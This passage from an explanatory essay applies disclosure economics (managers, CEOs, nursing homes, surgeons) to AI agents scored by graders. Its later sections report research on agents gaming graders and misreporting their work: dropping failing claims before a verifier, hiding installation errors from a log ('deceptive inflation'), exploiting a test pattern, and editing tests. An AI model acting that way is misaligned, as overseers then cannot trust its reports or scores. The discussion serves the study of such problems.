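She is also no longer guaranteed to keep at least half of the first-best value. The lottery described earlier pays 5 once in a thousand times and otherwise nothing. With careful investors, she chose it about once in 8,000 times. Trusting investors value her firm at 4 or more whatever happens, so she always chooses the lottery, and a firm that could have been worth 4 is worth 0.005 on average. Even a very small stake in the true result would stop her here, because she gains so little from switching to the lottery. To choose G over F, she needs the same outcome weight as with careful investors, but below that weight she now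 always picks F, whereas before she sometimes mixed the two.

Her choice can change even if only some investors are trusting. Suppose q = 3/4 and the share price is the average of all investors' valuations. If all investors are careful, she picks F half the time. If more than about 29% are trusting and value every silent firm at 4, she always picks F.

Trust in silent firms can sometimes improve decisions. The manager who chose between a certain 10 that she could never prove and a provable gamble on 0 or 6 took the gamble because investors undervalued silent firms. If investors always valued a silent firm at 10, she would be free to take the certain 10.

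Such trust may not last long. If managers always choose F and q = 1/2, silent firms are worth 2 on average, and investors who keep track of results should notice that they have been paying 4. The remark by Jin and colleagues about repeated feedback is relevant here, because a fund manager sees the earnings of hundreds of firms every quarter, while someone may choose a nursing home for a parent only once. Feedback does not fully solve the problem, since receivers in the urn experiment learned the colour after every round and were still too optimistic in the second half.

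Sellers behave as though choosing which results to show is profitable. Mutual fund companies advertise their better-performing funds, according to a 2009 study by Koehler and Mercer, cited by Farina and colleagues. If savers don't allow for this, a company could gain by launching many volatile funds and advertising the ones that do well. The advertising alone doesn't show that companies choose riskier funds for this reason, because a company would promote its best performers even if it had picked every fund with care.

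### CEOs with shares to sell

Most field evidence on firms concerns how much weight managers put on the current share price. In Edmans, Heinle and Huang's model of soft information, a manager who cares more about the price will cut investments whose value investors cannot see. This prediction is hard to test because a CEO with private bad news might both sell shares and cut investment, even if neither causes the other.

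Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, avoid this problem by studying when a CEO's shares and options vest, meaning that the CEO becomes free to sell or exercise them. Boards usually set vesting dates several years ahead, so they are unlikely to depend on the firm's current prospects. CEOs tend to sell when shares vest. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity is associated with $140,000 of extra sales in the same quarter, 16% of the average.

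The same increase in vesting equity also goes with a simultaneous annualized drop in the growth of research and capital spending equal to 0.2% of the firm's assets, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. In quarters when more equity vests, firms are also more likely to issue good news about future earnings, but no more likely to issue bad news. CEOs sell most of their shares just after the good news comes out. The firms then tend to beat analysts' forecasts by a narrow margin.

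Selectively disclosing good news fits the rule that an agent shows proof only when it helps. But a firm has to publish its earnings whether they are good or bad, so the cut in investment is better evidence that firms favour measurable results than that they gamble because they can stay silent about failures.

Edmans and colleagues consider two rival explanations. Boards may have timed the vesting dates to fall when good investments would run out, but they would have had to forecast individual quarters years ahead, as the pattern holds even for grants at least two years old. Alternatively, CEOs may normally invest too much, and the approaching sale may make them more disciplined. One might then expect them to cut other waste too, but operating costs and sales growth did not change. This evidence against the second explanation is indirect, because nobody can observe which of the cancelled investments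 would have paid off. A follow-up paper, *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019), accepts that it is difficult to show that such cuts erode long-term value.

Other studies that Edmans and colleagues cite add a little support. Ladika and Sautner found that investment also fell when a change in accounting rules led some firms to let options vest early, which makes careful timing by boards a less likely explanation. Flammer and Bansal found that firms performed better in the long run after shareholders proposed longer-term pay, which suggests that short-term pay had done some harm.

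A third finding, from Salitskiy (2015), links vesting equity to lower risk-taking. The disclosure models instead predict that a manager who controls the evidence will take more risk when she cares more about the share price. They do predict caution if outsiders such as short sellers are better placed than the manager to reveal bad results. A CEO about to sell shares may also avoid risk because so much of her wealth depends on the price that quarter. These explanations are hard to separate without a measure of who holds the evidence in each firm.

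### What happens when firms cannot misreport

Managers can also raise the share price by publishing false figures, a possibility the disclosure models rule out. Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina (2022), in *Information versus Investment*, ask what would happen if regulators could prevent such misreporting. In their model, managers want to reach an earnings target and keep earnings smooth. They can misreport, at the risk of being caught, or change their spending on intangible investment such as research, which counts as an expense immediately.

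Among American listed firms from 1999 to 2015, intangible investment was about 2.5% lower in periods when firms overstated their earnings, as identified from later corrections to their accounts. This could mean that managers cut investment and overstate earnings together to improve their reported results. It could also mean that being in trouble leaves firms short of money to invest and leads them to lie about their earnings.

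Terry and colleagues then use the estimated model to compare different rules:

| Rule | Change in firms' cost of capital | Change in firm value | Change in social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment so severe that nobody misreports | +0.3 percentage points | −5.7% | +0.1% |
| Managers have no reason to manipulate earnings | −0.14 percentage points | +2.4% | Small |

When managers cannot misreport earnings, they manipulate them by changing investment instead. The published figures are then accurate, but investors learn less from them about a firm's long-run value, because a good year may only mean that the manager cut research. In this simulation, managers invest at the wrong times because they respond to temporary swings in profit that they should ignore, but they do not invest less on average. Welfare barely changes because the extra investment creates new products that benefit people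 outside the firm.

Some regulation is still beneficial in the simulation. A punishment about 2.6 times as heavy as the estimated one would be best for society, and one about 2.3 times as heavy would be best for firm value. Much heavier punishments do harm when managers still have the same targets to reach.

These figures depend heavily on the model, since no country has eliminated misreporting. The model assumes that households buy shares through a better-informed intermediary, who makes more money when earnings are less informative. If share markets work differently, firms might lose much less than 5.7%. The model also fits less well when Terry and colleagues count only research spending as intangible investment.

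*Non-GAAP Reporting and Investment* applies the same kind of method to a voluntary form of disclosure. Many companies publish adjusted earnings alongside the official figure and decide for themselves what to leave out. Investors in the model anticipate this, but the manager's freedom to distort the adjusted figure still leads to inefficient investment, which costs the average firm just under 1% of its value. This setting is closer to that of an agent who chooses what to show, although the manager here distorts a number, while the agent in the disclosure models can only withhold it.

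*The Effects of Financial Reporting and Disclosure on Corporate Investment*, a 2019 review by Roychowdhury, Shroff and Verdi, finds the same two problems in most research on reporting and investment: several mechanisms could explain most findings, and researchers cannot observe whether an investment was efficient. Studies also tend to measure one effect at a time. For example, Fu and co-authors found in 2012 that more frequent reporting lowers a firm's cost of capital, and Kraft and co-authors found in 2018 that it leads managers to invest less. A regulator would need more than either result alone to decide how often firms should report.

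### Report cards for nursing homes

The Nursing Home Quality Initiative published American nursing homes' scores on some measures of quality but not on others. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that scores improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. She found no sign that homes cut staff or other inputs to quality, which suggests that they shifted effort towards the care covered by the published measures, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts.

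In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that nonprofit nursing homes responded as strongly as commercial ones. Care improved on the disclosed measures and worsened on those that were less fully disclosed. Profit therefore does not seem to be the main reason for the shift.

*Does Information Matter?*, a less conclusive study of the same policy, used data from 1999 to 2005 and took advantage of the report cards' earlier release in some pilot states. It found that the report cards generally had no effect on quality or on which homes people chose, although homes with more local competition improved more than others. Lu, however, found that demand did respond to the published scores. The findings on quality may be compatible, since gains on some measures and losses on others could cancel out in a broader average.

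The homes themselves report the data, so a home could also improve its published score by recording problems differently, without changing anyone's care. That alone would not explain why the unpublished scores got worse.

A factory experiment avoids some of these doubts, because the researchers introduced the incentive themselves. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for each unit they produced. Among 126 workers, quantity rose and quality, which the bonus did not reward, fell. The experiment supports the theory of divided effort, but because the workers were responding to pay, it does not show how strongly people respond when only their reputation is at stake.

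### Patients whom surgeons turn away

A hospital can improve its record by changing whom it treats. In 2003, Dranove and co-authors studied report cards for heart surgery. According to Farina and colleagues, the study found that the cards led providers to avoid high-risk patients, and that sicker patients had worse outcomes overall.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. A surgeon sees 100 patients a year. Eighty are low-risk, and 2% of them die after surgery. The other 20 are high-risk, and 15% die with surgery and 30% without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, the published death rate is 4.6%. If the surgeon turns away the high-risk patients, the rate falls to 2%, but six of those patients die instead of three.

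The surgeon in this example hides no results, because the published rate includes every death after surgery. The duty to publish all results, which corrected the manager's choice between F and G, applied to whichever project she picked. A surgeon's report card, by contrast, covers only operations, so it leaves out the deaths of patients the surgeon turned away. Publishing outcomes for everyone referred to a hospital, whether or not they had surgery, would reduce the incentive to turn patients away.

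Adjusting the death rate for patients' health can also help, but only as far as the records capture what the surgeon sees. If two patients have the same recorded risk but one looks much frailer, the surgeon still gains by refusing the frailer one. The surgeon's position is then similar to that of the doctor whose own examination the court could not inspect.

Sick patients' outcomes got worse under the report cards. They should have improved if the cards had merely steered these patients away from surgeons who were unlikely to help them. It is harder to tell whether surgeons were avoiding risk in general or only patients whose risk the published figures understated.

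## AI agents judged by results that can be checked

A company that trains an AI agent to repair software faces a problem like the one with surgeons' report cards. It may score the agent by running tests on the finished code or by having a person read a summary of the work. Either way, the agent's score depends only on the part of the result that the tests or the summary cover.

The manager's gamble required a hidden choice, control over the evidence, ambiguous silence and a payoff that depends on the observer's belief. An AI agent in training usually meets the last condition by design, because training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Its choice of strategy is less hidden than the manager's, since the company can record every command it runs. But these records can be very long and may leave out the reason for a choice. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026)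 found that agents reached different conclusions from the same data, and warns that their decisions may depend on prior beliefs that appear in neither the task nor the record.

An agent controls some of the evidence if it decides which claims to report. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) examines a checker that scores an agent's explanation by averaging over the claims in it. Suppose an agent could make ten claims, and six would pass. It scores 60% if it states all ten and 100% if it states only the six. If it can run the checker before it submits, it can identify the failing claims and drop them. The working version of this checker groups some claims together, so dropping one does not always change the score.

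An agent may also be silent even when it has nothing to hide. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to resolve conflicts between what they remembered and the procedures they had to follow. In 887 runs, the agent did so by calling a tool (sending a command to another program). In 876 of these, it produced no text because the response format left no room for an explanation. A grader can learn little from such silence, just as investors learn little from a manager's silence when few managers have proof.

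### Hiding results and learning from what shows

The manager hides a 0 because she knows what investors will conclude from it. An AI agent might reason the same way, but training can produce similar behaviour without any such reasoning. If a training program rewards whatever looks good to the grader, a strategy whose failures the grader can't see will score better than an equally good one whose failures are visible, and the agent will come to use the first strategy more often.

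The grader may also differ from careful investors, who mark down silent firms when they expect managers to hide bad results. A grading program gives missing evidence the same score, however often agents exploit this, until someone rewrites the program. Depending on that score, the program resembles investors who always trust silent firms or investors who always assume the worst about them.

Giving all unchecked work the same score can distort an agent's choice of strategy, even if the agent cannot hide anything. Suppose strategy A produces work worth 8 on average, which the grader can check 20% of the time, and strategy B produces work worth 6, which the grader can check 90% of the time. If unchecked work scores 0, A scores 1.6 on average and B scores 5.4, so training favours B. A scores higher only if unchecked work is given more than about 5.4.

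This problem would not arise if investors anticipated the agent's choice. If they expected B, they would value unchecked work at 6, and the agent would gain by switching to A, which would then earn 6.4. A generous fixed score would also favour A, but it would encourage any agent that can hide its failures to gamble.

Graders also make more mistakes on some kinds of work than others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders used in training, cites one that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. An agent that could choose its problems would have a reason to avoid hard ones under this grader, although the review does not test that. The share of wrong answers that the grader caught also fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. According to the review, random errors mostly slow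 learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger make training stall or collapse.

Some companies use another AI model as the judge, and it may interpret missing evidence differently from case to case. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) suggests that a judge with a prior opinion may treat an unresolved detail as a defect, or stop looking once it finds weak support. A narrow test that the judge can run leaves less room for either response. The paper bases this interpretation on differences between its datasets and did not measure the cause. If the interpretation is right, what the judge concludes from missing evidence depends partly on what someone told it beforehand, as well as on what the agent tends to hide.

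### When the evaluator sees only a log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is the closest formal work on AI. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person compares pairs of an agent's attempts and a training program steers the agent towards what the person prefers. The paper assumes that the person sees only part of what happened and fills in the rest from their beliefs, whereas earlier theory assumed that the person sees everything.

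Each strategy has a true value and an apparent value, which is what the evaluator thinks it is worth on average. Overestimation is the average amount by which she overrates the agent's attempts, counting attempts she does not overrate as zero. Underestimation is the same measure for attempts she underrates.

An agent shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the best strategy, it increases overestimation and looks better as a result. It shows overjustification if it reduces underestimation by making its good behaviour visible, but produces less true value as a result. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

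Training selects the strategy with the highest apparent value. If that strategy is not truly the best, their main theorem shows that it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always leave the same evidence. Its proof rests on the fact that, for any strategy,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation.

The selected strategy looks better than the best strategy but is worth less, so the left side is larger for the selected strategy. Its overestimation must therefore be higher, its underestimation must be lower, or both must be true.

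In one example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a package that depends on it. Success is worth 10 and failure is worth −5. If the installation works one time in ten, trying is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so the agent should stop. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can add an instruction that keeps errors out of the log but still lets a success appear. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

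When CUDA does not appear in the log, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. If she puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%, she values such a log at −3. Stopping always produces this log. Trying and hiding any errors produces it 90% of the time and a visible success otherwise, so on average she values this approach at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−3) = −1.7. The table also shows what happens if she is more suspicious.

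| Strategy | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −3.0 | −5.4 |
| Try, with errors hidden | −4.4 | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Try openly | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |

At 50% suspicion, training selects the hidden attempt, which is deceptive inflation. At 90%, it selects the open attempt, which is overjustification, because the agent attempts a bad installation only to show that it is not hiding one. The selected behavior changes at about 83%. Training never selects stopping at any level of suspicion, because a hidden attempt looks the same as stopping when it fails and better when it succeeds.

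Project F had the same advantage over G when investors expected G. Both agents take a bad gamble because its failures look like something more innocent. This comparison is an inference, since Lang and colleagues do not derive their results from the disclosure models.

A second example shows the opposite problem, in which the agent should act but nobody can see that it did. Installing NumPy, a Python package, works half the time. Success is worth 5 and failure is worth −1, so trying is worth 2 on average. The log normally records only failures. A detailed log would prove a success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it, so each success would be worth only 4 and trying would be worth 1.5 on average.

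If the log does not mention NumPy, the agent either installed it or never tried. An evaluator who puts the chance that it is installed above 30% will train the agent to skip the installation and still get credit for it. One who puts the chance below 30% will train the agent to use the detailed log. Neither will train it to install NumPy with the normal log, although that is the best strategy, because only an attempted installation can produce a visible failure.

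Lang and colleagues tested both examples by training on the choices of simulated evaluators. The agents switched strategies where the theory predicted, except in four cases in the NumPy example. When the training program accounted for what the evaluator could see, it found the best strategy in three of the four set-ups they compared. This correction requires knowing what the evaluator believes, which is hard to establish for real people.

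They also prove that apparent and true value are equal if the evaluator knows the agent's exact strategy and reasons perfectly. This resembles the case where investors can see which project the manager picked. Investors who could only anticipate her choice were in a weaker position, and the same reasoning can apply to the NumPy agent.

An evaluator who expected the agent to install NumPy with the normal log would take silence as proof of success, since failures appear in the log. The agent would then gain by skipping the installation. If she expected it to skip, she would give no credit for silence, and the agent would gain by using the detailed log. The only stable outcome is the detailed log, worth 1.5 instead of 2. A grader that learned not to treat silence as proof of success would therefore stop this agent from taking false credit, but the agent would still give up value to prove its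 success.

### Assistants that share the user's goals

A manager who cared only about the true result chose the best project. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI assistant with the same aims as its user may still have reasons to keep evidence from her. In the paper's model, an action interferes with the user's observations if another available action would have the same effects but give her more information.

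An AI assistant may withhold accurate information from a user for three reasons. First, it may know something it cannot communicate any other way. Suppose it has privately tested three programs and found that one is faulty. If it can only edit the list the user sees, it may remove the faulty program, even though this also removes accurate information about it. Second, it may want to learn the user's preferences, which her choice from limited information can reveal. This reason disappears if she can tell the assistant directly. Third, the user may make fewer mistakes when she has less information.

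A user who knows the assistant's policy can still form beliefs that are right on average, so Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception. A user who takes everything at face value has no such protection. In the researchers' experimental model, the assistant's incentive to interfere grew with the amount of private information it had, although interference also destroyed useful information.

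Emmons and colleagues relate their results to older theory on the value of information, not to voluntary disclosure. But the results limit what an auditor can infer when an assistant hides output. The assistant may be trying to look better than it is, or it may be trying to help by conveying something the user has no easier way to learn.

### The accuracy cost of checkable answers

The NumPy agent made its work visible through a log that nobody wanted to read. Making work visible may also reduce a model's accuracy. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. Human checkers, given 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate.

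Kirchner and colleagues then trained a model to convince a smaller one, the verifier. The larger model had to give either a correct and convincing solution (its "helpful" role) or an incorrect one that would fool the verifier, and the verifier learned from both. After several rounds, people were as good at checking solutions from the helpful role as they were at checking the original model's. The model was also more accurate than it had been at the start, but its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. They call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

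More recent work suggests that much of the tax is avoidable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions so that they are easy to check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the rewritten solutions got 56.9%. A single model trained to do both, with a method similar to the 2024 one, got 22.3%.

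They used small, older models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also note that the single model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could explain part of its poor score. In terms of the disclosure models, rewriting makes the better project easier to prove, so the agent has less reason to switch to a worse one. This is an inference, but it fits the earlier finding that even a modest chance of proof can make the better project worth choosing.

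Ordinary training does not reliably make answers easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) followed two families of models through training and used three AI raters to score how easy their answers were to verify. Accuracy on school mathematics rose by as much as 56 percentage points, while the verifiability score barely changed. The score fell after the stage that trains a model on preferences between answers, mostly for incorrect answers. For one model, it dropped from 0.717 to 0.602 on one class of incorrect answers.

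*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak link between how well models perform and how much their written reasoning reveals, and whether the link was positive or negative varied by model and subject.

Agents can also withhold useful information when doing so doesn't help them. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) required customer-service agents to use a tool for private reasoning. This often lowered their success rate, apparently because they told users less. GPT-4.1's success rate on retail tasks fell from 73% to 66%, but its success rate on airline tasks rose from 44% to 52%. Since telling users less apparently hurt the retail agents, a grader would have been wrong to assume that they were withholding information for their own advantage.

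### Agents that follow the payoff

None of these experiments offers an agent a choice between a better strategy and one whose results are easier to check. A direct test would give agents the same two strategies, vary only which results the grader sees, and compare their choices using a full evaluation that doesn't count toward the score.

The closest experiment, in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), is about giving up reward to reveal a fact that helps someone else. Each of two agents faces a decision with a hidden unsafe option that only the other agent can uncover. An agent can answer an easy question and keep a reward of 0.35, or forgo that reward and lose, say, another 0.10 to look up the other agent's hazard. In one version, the lookup ensures that the team succeeds, which is worth 1 in total. The lookup therefore always benefits the team, but it benefits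 the agent itself only if its share of that 1 is more than the 0.45 it gives up.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never looked up the hazard when its share was slightly too small and always did when the share was slightly larger than necessary. Across nine lookup costs, its switching point differed from the prediction by only 0.013 on average. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the predicted point.

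When a lookup was against its own interest, Opus paid for it 46% of the time and Claude Fable 5 did so 98% of the time. Both models understood the payoffs perfectly, and in some of their written explanations they prioritised keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. AI agents may therefore not always follow the incentives in a disclosure model, even when they understand them.

Malenfant also let an optimizer rewrite a model's instructions to improve its score. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its use of lookups fell from 51% to 0.3%. The rewritten instructions relied on a pattern in the test, in which the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Team success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A grader who saw only the team's success on the original test could not have distinguished this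 shortcut from real checking.

Malenfant bases the experiment on Bengt Holmström's theory of moral hazard in teams, which explains why people put too little effort into work that mostly benefits others. The connection to disclosure is again an inference, because the agents decide whether to uncover a fact about someone else's problem, not whether to show how their own project turned out.

Choosing a checkable strategy also differs from cheating. An agent cheats if, for example, it edits the tests so that broken code passes. An agent that picks strategy B over strategy A does the work that the grader measures, but it passes up better work. A test for cheating would not detect this loss, because an agent that never cheats could still pick the more checkable strategy every time.

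### Which mathematics problems to try

Companies that want to show what their models can do also have to choose projects. Mathematics suits them because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for example, the company's model solved open problems and then formalized each argument in Lean, one of these languages.

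In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Within a day, it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Readers can therefore calculate that OpenAI reported solutions or progress on about 9% of them, which they could not do from the manuscripts alone. Disclosing the number of problems attempted leaves much less room to hide failures than releasing only the successes.

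Some mathematicians object to the choice of target. A month earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had published a declaration against AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. Terence Tao, who signed it, posted it on his blog (Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). The declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

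The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems. As the Chinese journalist 刘 (2026) describes their argument in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for understanding. A famous problem used to be a useful landmark because solving it usually required new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught to students. If companies race to settle whether statements are true, they may get answers without those ideas. Hasty announcements also leave too little time to identify new methods and credit earlier work. The medallists still think AI could speed up real mathematical understanding.

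Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues the other side in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. For example, the classification of finite simple groups took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but Tim Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, published his reasons for not signing.

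OpenAI has its own reasons for choosing these problems. It says it believes mathematicians would consider the problems in its *Ten advances* release of substantial interest to their fields. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, it tried a collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős to test whether advanced models can contribute to frontier research. OpenAI has also tried research problems whose solutions are hard to judge without expert review, and it published its attempts at ten of them in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

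The medallists' own argument about proxies resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of teachers who neglect curiosity to raise test scores. The medallists do not claim that OpenAI hides failures or picks problems because it can prove the answers, so applying the disclosure models to its choice of problems is an inference. To support it, one would need to know which more valuable projects OpenAI passed over because it could not have proved their results, which cannot be learned from the problems it tried.

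The computing may also be inexpensive. OpenAI estimates that finding the solutions in *Ten advances* would cost about $2,000 at the public prices of one of its models. The medallists are more concerned that students and researchers may lose problems that would have taught them how to develop new ideas.
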